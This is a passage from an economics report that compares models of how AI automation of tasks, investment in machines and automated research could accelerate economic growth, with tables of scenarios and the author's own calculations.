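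*On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which would matter most in a world where AI does not take off quickly. The launch announcement for *GATE* acknowledges that the model also assumes software can replace people at every task, when in practice much physical work would need robots. This is probably the most damaging criticism for estimates of the share of tasks, because AI without capable robots could automate office work quickly and then stop well short of 100 percent.

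### If AI can never do some tasks

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an earlier study, gives numbers for that case. It starts from Davidson's 2023 model, in which, as in GATE, larger training runs let AI do more tasks. Davidson's model has no planner. He assumes instead that investment speeds up once companies and governments notice how much AI could be worth.

The adaptation permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can take over. Regulation or customer preference might create such a cap. State bar associations threatened the start-up DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have an AI system advise a lawyer in court, and governments may never let machines serve as judges. Some customers prefer people. Expensive buildings, for example, still employ doormen although automatic doors are common.

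The last column gives the caps as shares of all tasks, assuming that Davidson's list covers the work people do now (this report's calculation).

| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth per year | Years with growth above 10% | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | none | 85% |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 | 89% |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 | 96% |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 | 98% |
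| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 | 99% |
| 99% | 81% | 2037–2100 | 99.8% |
| 100% (no cap) | 85% | from 2037 | 100% |

With any cap on automation, growth eventually falls back, but it can first rise sharply and stay high for years. If people kept a fifth of today's work forever, the economy would still have about 14 years of growth above 10 percent.

The table does not show growth at the moment when AI reaches each share. Growth passes 10 percent in 2038 in the run with a cap of 90 percent, and in 2037 in the run without a cap. The two runs should be identical until AI can do 90 percent of tasks, so in the run without a cap, AI must have passed 90 percent before growth passed 10 percent. Automation in Davidson's model moves faster than the economy can build the machines needed to use it.

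In the same model, AI that can do 40 percent of tasks is eventually enough to produce growth above 10 percent. But in the uncapped economy, AI becomes able to do more than 90 percent of tasks before growth gets that high.

### A long tail of hard tasks

Some tasks may be possible for AI but extremely hard. The adaptation also tests this possibility by moving a fraction of tasks into a tail that takes 1,000, a million or a billion times more training compute to finish. Each cell gives peak growth, then the time from when growth first exceeds 10 percent until full automation.

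| Tasks in the tail | 1,000 times more compute | A million times | A billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59%, 6 years | 59%, 9 years | 60%, 15 years |
| 30% | 56%, 8 years | 35%, 12 years | 35%, 24 years |
| 50% | 75%, 9 years | 45%, 16 years | 37%, 41 years |

Without a tail, growth peaks at 109 percent, and full automation follows five years after growth passes 10 percent. The peak is higher than the 85 percent in the capped runs because this version spreads tasks differently across levels of compute, so the two sets of results are only loosely comparable. Still, a tail of 10 percent gives about the same peak growth as a cap at 90 percent, because tasks that take a billion times more compute have, for a while, much the same effect on growth as tasks that can't be automated.

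The tail delays full automation by up to several decades but hardly delays the acceleration. Growth passes 10 percent in 2037 or 2038 in every run with a tail, and in 2035 without one. GATE's wide gap has a different effect because it spreads *all* the remaining tasks over a greater range of compute, which also slows the automation of the easy ones. How much a few very hard tasks raise the threshold share therefore depends on whether the rest of the work is hard too.

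## How much do investment and the supply of machines matter?

The growth formula and the output ceiling behind it assume plenty of machines for every automated task. If AI learned to do 90 percent of all tasks next year, somebody would still have to build the chips, power stations and robots to do the work, and most of the gain would come only after they were built.

### Too few machines

With σ at 0.5, the earlier formula for output from K machines and L workers is simple enough to work by hand:

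$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\beta^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-\beta)^2}{L}}$$

One unit of K is enough machinery to do as much of a task as one worker. The first fraction in the denominator is the drag on output from a shortage of machines, and the second is the drag from a shortage of workers. With L set to 1, an economy without machines produces 1, and the others produce the following (own arithmetic):

| Machines (K) | Output, 50% of tasks automated | Output, 90% automated | Output, 99% automated | Share that gives the most output |
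|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% |

An economy that has automated 90 percent of its tasks has an output ceiling of 100, but with one machine per worker it produces barely more than an economy with no machines. Adding machines raises output much more when there are few of them. Going from 1 to 10 machines per worker multiplies output by nine, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only two-thirds.

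In the top row, automating half the tasks gives *more* output than automating 90 percent. At 90 percent, one machine is spread across nine-tenths of the tasks while the worker does the other tenth, so each human task gets nine times as much work as each automated one. A sensible firm would move people back to the automated tasks, where their work is worth more, until machines did only half. So the share of tasks that machines actually do depends on how many machines there are, and AI's abilities only set an upper limit on it.

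Korinek and Suh (2024) prove in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that, with a fixed stock of machines, automation stops raising output once the share of tasks automated reaches K/(K + L). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can.) Beyond that point, output is proportional to K + L, however many more tasks AI learns to do. The cut-off is the same for any σ above zero. Complete automation doubles output in one of their charts, which has equal numbers of machines and workers, and raises it elevenfold in another, which has ten machines per worker.

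Trammell and Korinek describe the same effect by comparing automation to an invention that makes labour more productive and capital *less* productive. At σ = 0.5, going from 50 to 90 percent automation makes each worker count for 25 times as much in the formula and each machine for less than a third as much (own arithmetic).

### What more saving can do

Suppose Jones and Tonetti are right that machines do 81 percent of the tasks in US private business and earn 42 percent of its income. The formula then gives the number of machines per worker, and with it the most that automation could add if nobody built any more (own arithmetic):

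| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain from more automation, same machines | 19% | 62% |
| Share of all tasks at which that gain stops | 90% | 96% |
| Largest gain from more machines, same tasks | 26% | 72% |

Even the estimated gains from automation alone are generous, because they assume that one kind of machine can be converted into another at no cost, such as a combine harvester into a server rack. Either kind of progress without the other raises output only modestly before the gains stop, so sustained rapid growth needs both.

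A higher saving rate therefore can't produce lasting growth at a fixed share of tasks. If 5 percent of machines wear out each year and each machine costs one unit of output, the economy with 90 percent of its tasks automated settles at an output of about 80 when households save 20 percent of output. It settles at about 90 when they save 40 percent. Doubling the saving rate makes the economy 13 percent richer in the end, which adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth if the change takes two decades (own arithmetic). After that, the extra saving only replaces worn-out machines in a larger stock.

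Saving matters much more while the automated share is rising, because each newly automated task needs its own machines. If automation shifts income towards capital, saving could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly from capital save more than people who live mainly from wages, but they also cite models in which retired people, who want to spend soon, own most of the capital.

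### When automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh calculate how much investment could affect output as automation proceeds. Their lower bound keeps the stock of machines at its starting level, and their upper bound assumes machines appear as soon as they are worth building. For any household with ordinary preferences about spending over time, output lies between these bounds. In their calibration, machines do 61 percent of tasks at the start. By the time AI can do 90 percent, output could be between 1.3 and 12 times its starting level (own arithmetic). I find this range more informative than most forecasts because the share of tasks is the same at both ends.

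They also work out what happens in the long run if machines become able to do a constant fraction, x, of the remaining tasks each year. Let G be the rate at which the economy could grow if machines did every task and only the building of more machines limited growth.

| Automation rate | Long-run growth of output | What limits growth |
|---|---|---|
| x up to (1 − σ)G | x/(1 − σ) | the pace of automation |
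| x above (1 − σ)G | G | the pace of investment |

The top row repeats the growth formula, assuming no improvement in people's skills. The bottom row is the investment limit that Aghion and colleagues noted. In the calibration, σ is 0.5 and G is 18 percent a year, so raising the automation rate above 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year adds nothing more to long-run growth. If x is also above G, wages eventually stop growing, because people are no longer scarce relative to machines.

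G is that high because households in the model save 56 percent of output. Each year a machine produces half its own cost and 10 percent of machines wear out, so growth of 18 percent requires that much saving. If households saved 30 percent, G would be only 5 percent, and automation would outpace investment at any x above 2.5 percent. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the rate Jones and Tonetti assume in their model, G would be zero (own arithmetic). These machines are less productive than the ones in Aghion and colleagues' example, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, but the dependence on saving is general.

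Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In "business as usual", x is 1 percent and output grows about 2 percent a year. In two others, AI becomes able to do every task, after 20 years in one and five in the other, and growth settles at 18 percent a year. Korinek's NBER summary, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes both as having more than tenfold growth in output and collapsing wages.

In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years, when AI can do roughly 84 percent of tasks (own arithmetic). The economy then has too few machines to do all the tasks AI can do, so AI learning another task adds nothing to output until more machines are built. The last tasks matter most when machines are plentiful, but they may hardly matter when AI first masters them if machines are still scarce.

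In the fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly and the rest slowly over a long period. Wages collapse at first, as in the five-year case, but by about year nine the economy has built enough machines that labor is scarce relative to them again, and wages recover.

All four simulations let existing machines switch tasks freely. Korinek and Suh also consider machines that suit only one kind of work. In that case, if AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, the computing power to run it doesn't exist yet, so people keep doing those tasks and output doesn't jump. Investment then shifts heavily to computing, which earns much more than other capital until the shortage ends. This fits the AI industry of recent years fairly well.

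A more lasting shortage could come from raw materials. When Korinek and Suh add a mineral in fixed supply that accounts for 10 percent of income, output in the business-as-usual scenario levels off even though automation continues, because building more machines eventually stops being worthwhile. That scenario includes no general technical progress, which would let the economy produce more with the same amount of the mineral. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely soon. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today, and humanity uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

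Erdil and Besiroglu report that their predictions of explosive growth hold with or without investment delays, as long as the other parameters are realistic. Delays matter less for these predictions because a single year of explosive growth satisfies their definition. Delays matter much more for the share of tasks at which growth picks up, because AI can keep learning new tasks while the economy builds machines for the ones it has already learned.

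### Fifteen percent growth with AI on 30 percent of tasks

Korinek and colleagues published a set of scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI company Anthropic. In their extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent a year when AI is doing only 30 percent of the work people did in 2024, which seems at first to contradict the points above.

The model counts wage-weighted task instances, such as one contract review. It multiplies the share of labour tasks that AI affects by the share of instances in which people use it. The estimates for mid-2026 are 14 percent and 10 percent, so AI is used in 1.4 percent of task instances. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work, with assistance to a worker given half weight. The 10 percent is a judgment based on US Census Bureau surveys. It is lower than the roughly 18 percent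 of firms that used AI in late 2025 because those firms use it for only some tasks and only some of the time.

The 2030 values are assumptions, and the authors attach no probabilities to them. (The cost savings in the table are own arithmetic from the paper's productivity gains.)

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks that use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
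| All labour task instances that use AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that use with no worker involved | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Cost saving per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Capital stock, above the path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP, above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

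Even in the substantial scenario, growth is faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, when the US economy grew 4.7 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI does 27 percent of today's labour tasks on its own and helps people with another 3 percent. If machines already do 81 percent of all tasks, this would raise their share to 86 percent (own arithmetic).

Growth in the extreme scenario is so high because AI's share of task instances rises so fast. On the paper's curves, the share goes from 7 percent at the start of 2028 to 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent at the start of 2030. During 2029, machines take over about 15 percent of the remaining labour tasks, almost nine times the average US rate since 1950. If machines were plentiful and workers changed jobs at once, the growth formula would give 30 percentage points of extra growth. The extra growth in the scenario is a little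 under half of that (own arithmetic).

Part of the shortfall arises because workers can't easily change occupation. If they could do so freely, GDP in 2030 would be about 43 percent above the path without AI instead of 32 percent (own calculation from the model's equations). The rest of the shortfall comes from the limited supply of machines.

### Who pays for the machines?

The model describes the supply of capital with a single number. For every 1 percent that the rental price of capital rises above its path without AI, the capital stock is 3 percent larger. A study of household wealth by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo suggests a value of about 6, but only after decades of adjustment, and they also cite evidence for lower values. Korinek and colleagues use half that value. They say 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but defend it on the grounds that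 investors around the world finance computing capacity, which takes only a year or two to build.

The results depend heavily on this number, because in the extreme scenario extra capital contributes more than one and a half times as much to the gain in GDP as higher TFP does (own arithmetic). Korinek and colleagues rerun the scenarios with other values, but report the effect only on GDP, not on growth. The growth rates below are therefore estimates that assume growth scales with the GDP gain (own arithmetic).

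| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: capital above the path without AI | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |
| Extreme: GDP above the path without AI | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extreme: growth, estimated except at 3 | 11% | 15.4% | 17% | 19% |
| Substantial: GDP above the path without AI | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Substantial: growth, estimated except at 3 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

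Growth in the extreme scenario stays above 10 percent throughout, but growth in the substantial scenario falls below 5 percent if capital is scarce. The average wage is even more sensitive to the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, it ends up 9 percent lower than without AI at an elasticity of 1, and 30 percent higher if capital is unlimited. The flexibility of cognitive workers' wages matters less for GDP, which gains 37 percent if those wages are fully flexible and 29 percent if they are very rigid, though it has a large effect on unemployment.

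The paper doesn't run the case with an elasticity of zero, which is the one-machine economy from the first table. In that case, machines would become so expensive that firms would give some of the automated work back to people (own arithmetic).

But even the low-elasticity run requires very high investment. Without AI, the capital stock is worth about three and a half years of output. Making it 56 percent larger means building extra capital worth almost two years of output between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Together with ordinary investment, this would take roughly 80 percent of what the economy would have produced each year without AI. At an elasticity of 1, it would take nearly 60 percent (own arithmetic). Even if AI raised GDP by 32 percent from the first day and households saved all of the extra output, that would pay for little more than half of the extra capital in the main version.

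A single country could borrow much of the money abroad, as the paper allows, but the whole world could not. Even GATE's planner invests only about a quarter of world output in AI. So I doubt the world economy could grow at anything like 15 percent in 2030, even if AI progressed exactly as in the extreme scenario, unless the machines turned out to be much cheaper than they are in the model.

The scenarios also stop too early to show whether the growth would last. The 15.4 percent figure comes from near the steepest part of the curve. If the same curves continued, AI's share of task instances would reach 42 percent in 2031, 51 percent in 2032 and 60 percent in 2034, close to the model's maximum of 62 percent, which is all cognitive work. The fraction of remaining labour tasks that machines take over each year would drop from about 17 percent in 2030 to 3 percent in 2034 (own arithmetic). Growth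 would then fade unless robots had started doing physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and give this as the main reason for ending their scenarios in 2030.

They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expect of AI and ran the model on the answers. The median result is 5.3 percent growth in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The typical respondent expects AI to be more capable than that scenario assumes, but expects people to stay involved in about half of its work. The middle half of the results ranges from 3 to 10 percent, so the public disagrees about as much as economists do.

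### If machines keep getting cheaper

Falling prices could reduce the investment bill, and the idea that they might drive growth is older than modern AI. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a model in which machines that can replace people raise growth tenfold or more. The 2001 version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, ties the growth rate directly to the price of computers:

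$$g = \frac{g_A + s_L n + s_C p}{1 - s_K - s_C}$$

Here g_A is general technical progress, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The three s terms measure how much output depends on human labour (s_L), computers (s_C) and other capital. Hanson's starting values for them are 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. When computers take over human work, part of s_L moves to s_C. That work then benefits from falling computer prices. The denominator also shrinks, because extra output pays for more computers.

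With technology improving 1 percent a year, population growing 1.5 percent and computer prices halving every two years, growth is 4.3 percent before machines replace anyone and 45 percent once they have replaced everyone. Hanson also tries a case in which people keep a fifth of their work, perhaps because customers like being served by a human. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The table extends the calculation to other shares and other price trends (own arithmetic, apart from Hanson's three cases in the first column):

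| Share of human work that computers take over | Prices halve every 2 years | Prices halve every 4 years | Prices constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 10% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 17% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 31% | 17% | 3.8% |
| All | 45% | 25% | 4.3% |

In Hanson's model, growth passes 10 percent when computers have taken over a quarter of human work. But if computers stopped getting cheaper, growth would be no faster than it was at the start, even if they replaced every worker.

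The low threshold also depends on σ, which is 1 in Hanson's model. With σ below 1, cheaper computers would only bring the economy closer to its ceiling.

Falling prices don't remove the investment problem either. Hanson assumes that the economy can build any machine instantly and that machines never wear out. Even so, with the simplest investor preferences in the paper and a discount rate of 2 percent, the economy would have to invest about 74 percent of its output to grow at 45 percent a year, compared with 36 percent before growth accelerates (own arithmetic). Cheap computers still need buildings, power and equipment, and in this model these have to grow at 45 percent a year too.

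Hanson's second model lets computers take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Automation then depends on wages as well as computer prices, much as it does in Jones and Tonetti's work 25 years later. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job 75 percent of the way along the list as in the job 25 percent of the way along. Computers could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years if their prices halved every two years and output per person grew 22 percent a year. The output condition is demanding, because rising wages make firms want so many more machines.

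In a final variation, technology improves and computers get cheaper as production experience accumulates, instead of at a fixed pace. Moving less than 4 percent of human work to computers then cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 4 percent removes any limit on growth. This is the lowest threshold in the literature covered here, but I wouldn't put much weight on it, because Hanson chose the strength of the learning effect to reproduce normal growth, and the values that do so happen to leave the economy already very close to explosive growth.

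## Does automating research bring the acceleration forward?

Automating research could speed up growth through Jones and Tonetti's flywheel, in which automation helps produce new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. New ideas raise both terms of the growth formula, g₀ + x/(1 − σ). People improve faster at their tasks, which raises the first term, and firms automate more tasks each year, which raises the second.

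The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most of the models here are semi-endogenous, meaning research causes growth but each advance takes more research than the last. A one-off increase in research therefore makes the economy richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Lasting growth needs ever-increasing research effort, which in these models ultimately comes from a growing population. Estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that whenever productivity rises 1 percent, research effort has to rise about 3 percent to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Machines that do research could increase that effort much faster than population growth can.

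### How strong is the loop?

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a single number, Φ. If output rises by 1 percent, the research it pays for eventually raises output per person by a further Φ percent:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s}{1-s}\,\theta_k\right)$$

The fraction in front gives the effect of research on the stock of ideas. λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do. φ measures how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones, and it is negative if the search gets harder as the stock grows. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, so 1 percent more research eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas.

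The bracket covers the step from ideas to output. When the stock of ideas grows 1 percent, people improve by θℓ percent and machines by θk percent. The improvement in machines is weighted by s, capital's share of income. Dividing by 1 − s adds the effect of investment, because an economy with more output also builds more machines.

| | Private business | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas gained from 1% more research | 0.33% | 0.33% |
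| Output gained from 1% more ideas, through people | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Output gained from 1% more ideas, through machines | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The two middle rows are this report's own calculations. In the private business case, an extra 1 percent of output leads to a further 0.95 percent, which leads to a further 0.90 percent. The rounds keep shrinking, and their total, including the original 1 percent, is 20 percent. In the computer case, each round is about twice as large as the last, so the total has no limit and growth explodes.

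When Φ is below 1, growth in output per person settles at

$$g_y = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent, that is 19 percent a year. If the population stopped growing, the long-run rate would be zero.

The 19 percent figure is very sensitive to its inputs because Φ is close to 1. It depends on capital's share of income settling at about 36 percent. At 35 percent, long-run growth would be 10 percent a year, and at 38 percent growth would explode (own arithmetic). The actual share in US private business was 42 percent in 2023. The other weak point is ChatGPT's estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti also show that Φ roughly equals the growth formula's result at the initial pace of automation, divided by total output growth. If x was half of ChatGPT's figure, Φ would be about 0.6 under this version and long-run growth would be 1.3 percent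 (own arithmetic).

The share of tasks automated, β, doesn't appear in Φ, but continued automation keeps Φ high. If people kept some tasks forever, s would fall to zero, leaving only people's own improvement in the bracket. Φ would drop to 0.17 and growth to 0.2 percent a year (own arithmetic). That is below Jones and Tonetti's 0.5 percent, because people would improve more slowly if a slow-growing economy funded fewer new ideas.

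### Why an explosion takes decades

To show the timing, Jones and Tonetti use a simpler equation in which the growth rate rises with income raised to the power Φ − 1. Income then becomes infinite after

$$t = \frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g}$$

years, where g is the growth rate at the start. With Φ at 2.06, each doubling of income roughly doubles the growth rate. Starting from 4.2 percent, the first doubling takes almost 12 years, the second under six, the third under three, and all the rest together less than three. Other starting points give very different dates (own arithmetic):

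| Φ | Years to infinite income, starting at 2% growth | Starting at 4.2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 500 | 238 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 48 |
| 2.06 | 47 | 22 |
| 3 | 25 | 12 |

In the full simulation of the computer case, the explosion takes about 40 years, not 22, partly because research takes effect slowly. Φ includes the whole eventual effect of extra research, but at the model's starting values only half of that effect occurs within 23 years (own arithmetic).

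The loop's own contribution can be isolated by fixing the growth of ideas at its 2020 rate of 1 percent a year, so that extra output no longer produces extra ideas. The rows without the loop come from a simplified version of the model (own arithmetic):

| Growth in income per person | 2040 | 2060 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, with the loop | 2.2% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Private business, without it | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
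| Computers, with the loop | 9.6% | explosive | explosive |
| Computers, without it | 5.2% | 5.6% | 6.2% |

In the private business case, the loop adds almost nothing in the first 40 years. In the computer case, it brings 5 percent growth forward by about a decade, and without it growth would never reach 10 percent. By 2040, machines do about 90 percent of all tasks without the loop and 91 or 92 percent with it, but growth is nearly twice as fast with the loop because x is rising faster.

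These simulations can't show what happens if AI automates research before other work. Research in the model uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research tasks and production tasks at the same pace.

### When AI research comes first

AI companies already use AI to improve AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In the model, better technology speeds up research directly (the technological loop), and higher output pays for more research (the economic loop). Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

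A version with one sector and only the economic loop shows how such a condition works. Set σ at 1, so that there are no bottlenecks, and let a be capital's exponent in production and b its exponent in research. A 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output by 1/(1 − a) percent, because the economy builds more machines. Research gets its share of those machines, which raises research effort by b/(1 − a) percent. With the estimate of research difficulty that Korinek and colleagues use, growth is explosive if

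$$\frac{b}{1-a} > 3.1$$

Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income, so a is 0.4, and machines take over all research, so b is 1. The left side is then only 1.7, so growth doesn't explode unless machines also take over 46 percent of today's labour tasks in production. If machines advanced equally in research and production, growth would explode once they had taken over 59 percent of today's labour tasks in both (own arithmetic). As shares of all tasks, these thresholds are about 90 and 92 percent. The first case agrees with Trammell and Korinek, who find that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not produce it on its own.

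Davidson and colleagues find much lower thresholds. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where output in the model becomes infinite. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so even if all of it counted as research, machines would have taken over only about 7 percent of today's work, or 82 percent of all tasks (own arithmetic).

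The technological loop makes such a low threshold possible. When AI does all software research, making software 1 percent more efficient gives 1 percent more research effort on the same chips, with no need to wait for the economy to grow. Progress accelerates if the next improvement is less than 1 percent harder to find. The loop is also fast because AI software already improves quickly. In the timing formula, an economy growing 2 percent a year would need a Φ above 9 to explode in six years. Algorithms that become 70 percent more efficient each year, as at the start of GATE, would need a Φ of only 1.3 (own arithmetic).

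Whether software meets that condition is very uncertain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for producing more chips. Forethought's argument is qualitative and relies on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so these estimates are not independent support for the model.

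Faster AI progress also doesn't necessarily make output grow much faster. With σ below 1, an unlimited supply of software makes the economy only a percent or two richer. Better AI software matters far more if it lets AI do other tasks, as it does in GATE. If automated research made training compute in that model grow tenfold a year instead of threefold, economic growth would reach 30 percent when AI could do 16 percent of tasks on GATE's scale, rather than 60 percent of them. That 16 percent corresponds to 7 percent of the work people do today (own arithmetic).

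That estimate assumes that machines are plentiful and workers change tasks at once, and neither is likely at such a pace. Better algorithms alone also couldn't sustain that pace for long. Under GATE's default limit on their total gain, they can automate about 60 percentage points of tasks, and the rest has to come from more or better chips.

### Why another model finds almost no effect

The six-year result seems to contradict another that Korinek also co-wrote. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

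The effect is small because research spending in the model is a fixed share of GDP. When GDP is 32 percent above its path without AI, research spending is also 32 percent higher, which raises a growth rate of one or two percent by less than a third. Even if the gap in GDP lasted forever, the stock of ideas would end up only 10 percent larger, and getting halfway there would take about 15 years (own arithmetic). In Jones and Tonetti's terms, Φ here is only 0.35, partly because new ideas improve workers but not machines (own arithmetic).

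In the model, new ideas also don't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues set the path of AI's abilities in advance, and they say this path already includes any gains from AI improving itself. The 0.6 percent therefore measures how much AI speeds up the rest of research by 2030 and excludes the technological loop that drives Davidson and colleagues' result. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the innovation effect a likely lower bound.

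They could be right about ordinary research and still miss most of the effect if AI multiplied research effort directly. If AI made research input ten times as large from mid-2026, the stock of ideas in their equation would be about 35 percent larger by the start of 2030, instead of 0.6 percent larger (own arithmetic). The two papers therefore disagree mostly about whether AI only makes research budgets larger, as it does for every other part of the economy, or makes research many times more productive.

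For the share of tasks, the Anthropic Institute's result means that research barely changes the threshold before 2030.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Research is also a collection of tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of Aghion's, suggested in a 2025 paper that bottlenecks among these tasks could limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research. Machines can run an experiment or analyse its results, but in his view people must still decide which hypothesis to test. As Charles Jones and Tonetti note, Benjamin Jones's analysis uses each task's share of research costs, which is easier to observe than a count of tasks.

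Applying the output ceiling to research shows how severe the limit could be. The table gives the share of research tasks that machines would have to do to make research ten times as productive, if their output on those tasks were unlimited (own arithmetic):

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers move to the remaining tasks | 80% | 68% |
| Researchers stay on the tasks they did before | 99.5% | 90% |

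Jones's optimistic scenario includes billions of virtual research assistants working 100 times faster than people. In the bottom row, even these assistants could not make research ten times as productive until they could do at least nine-tenths of the work. The top row is probably closer to reality for tasks such as writing code, because a scientist who no longer has to program can spend the time choosing experiments. That row is less realistic when the remaining work is physical. Someone who used to analyse data can't necessarily run a chemistry laboratory, and doubling the staff doesn't shorten a six-month experiment.

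Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over tasks quickly enough. The growth formula gives an idea of how quickly that is. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, and researchers move, research effort grows by x/(1 − σ) a year. Productivity growth speeds up only if research effort grows more than 3.1 times as fast as productivity already does. With labour earning 60 percent of income, the extra growth in output per worker eventually settles at

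$$\frac{x}{0.6 \times 3.1 \times (1-\sigma)} = \frac{0.54\,x}{1-\sigma}$$

Automating research tasks adds about half as much long-run growth as automating production tasks at the same pace. For research automation alone to produce 10 percent growth, machines would have to take over 9 percent of the remaining research tasks every year if σ = 0.5, or 13 percent if σ = 0.3. After ten years, machines would be doing 61 percent of the research tasks that people do today at the lower rate, or 73 percent at the higher rate (own arithmetic).

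The true requirement may be higher. The 3.1 estimate comes from data in which each researcher counts the same over time, although computers and better instruments were already taking over some of the work. If that raised researchers' effective output, the difficulty of finding ideas has been rising faster than the estimate implies.

Research is a small part of the economy, however, so machines could take over most of it while their share of all work rose by only a few percentage points. An acceleration that started in research could therefore begin when machines do only a small share of all tasks. Automating research alone would keep growth at 10 percent only if machines kept taking over research tasks at the same rate, including those that need a laboratory.

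## How strongly do tasks depend on one another, and can that change?

The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, appears in almost every formula for growth under automation, but nobody has measured it directly for a whole economy. That would require a price and a quantity for every task, but firms usually pay a salary to someone who does dozens of tasks. National statistics record wages, hours and payments to the owners of machines, so economists estimate how easily capital substitutes for labour and use that to infer σ.

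### From capital and labour to tasks

Suppose wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If people and machines keep the tasks they do now, firms can respond only by using a little more of the tasks machines do and a little less of the tasks people do. Machines per worker then rise by σ times 10 percent, or 3 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti prove that when task assignments are fixed, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour equals σ.

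However, when wages rise, firms also give some human tasks to machines, which further raises the number of machines per worker. This makes the elasticity between capital and labour larger than σ, so an estimate of it gives only an upper bound on σ. The size of the gap depends on how many tasks cost about the same whether a machine or a person does them. Restrepo and two co-authors (2025) state the general principle that how easily one input replaces another depends on comparative advantage across tasks.

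The gap can be very wide. In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, the elasticity between capital and labour after firms have reassigned tasks works out at roughly

$$\varepsilon = \sigma + \frac{1}{\mu\, s_K}$$

where μ is the steepness with which tasks get harder for machines and s_K is capital's share of income. In the long run that share settles at 1/(μ(1 − σ)), so the last term equals 1 − σ whatever the value of μ, and ε is 0.3 + 0.7, or 1.0 (own arithmetic). The same 10 percent rise in wages now brings 10 percent more machines per worker. Someone who studied that economy over several decades might conclude that it had no bottlenecks, although σ was 0.3 all along.

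### The estimates

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies, and found an average of 0.9. They attribute this high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that omit the equation relating firms' use of capital to its cost. Without those problems, the mean is 0.3.

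Jones and Tonetti cite this result in support of setting σ at 0.3. But their own argument implies that a central guess should be lower, if 0.3 is the highest value the meta-analysis allows.

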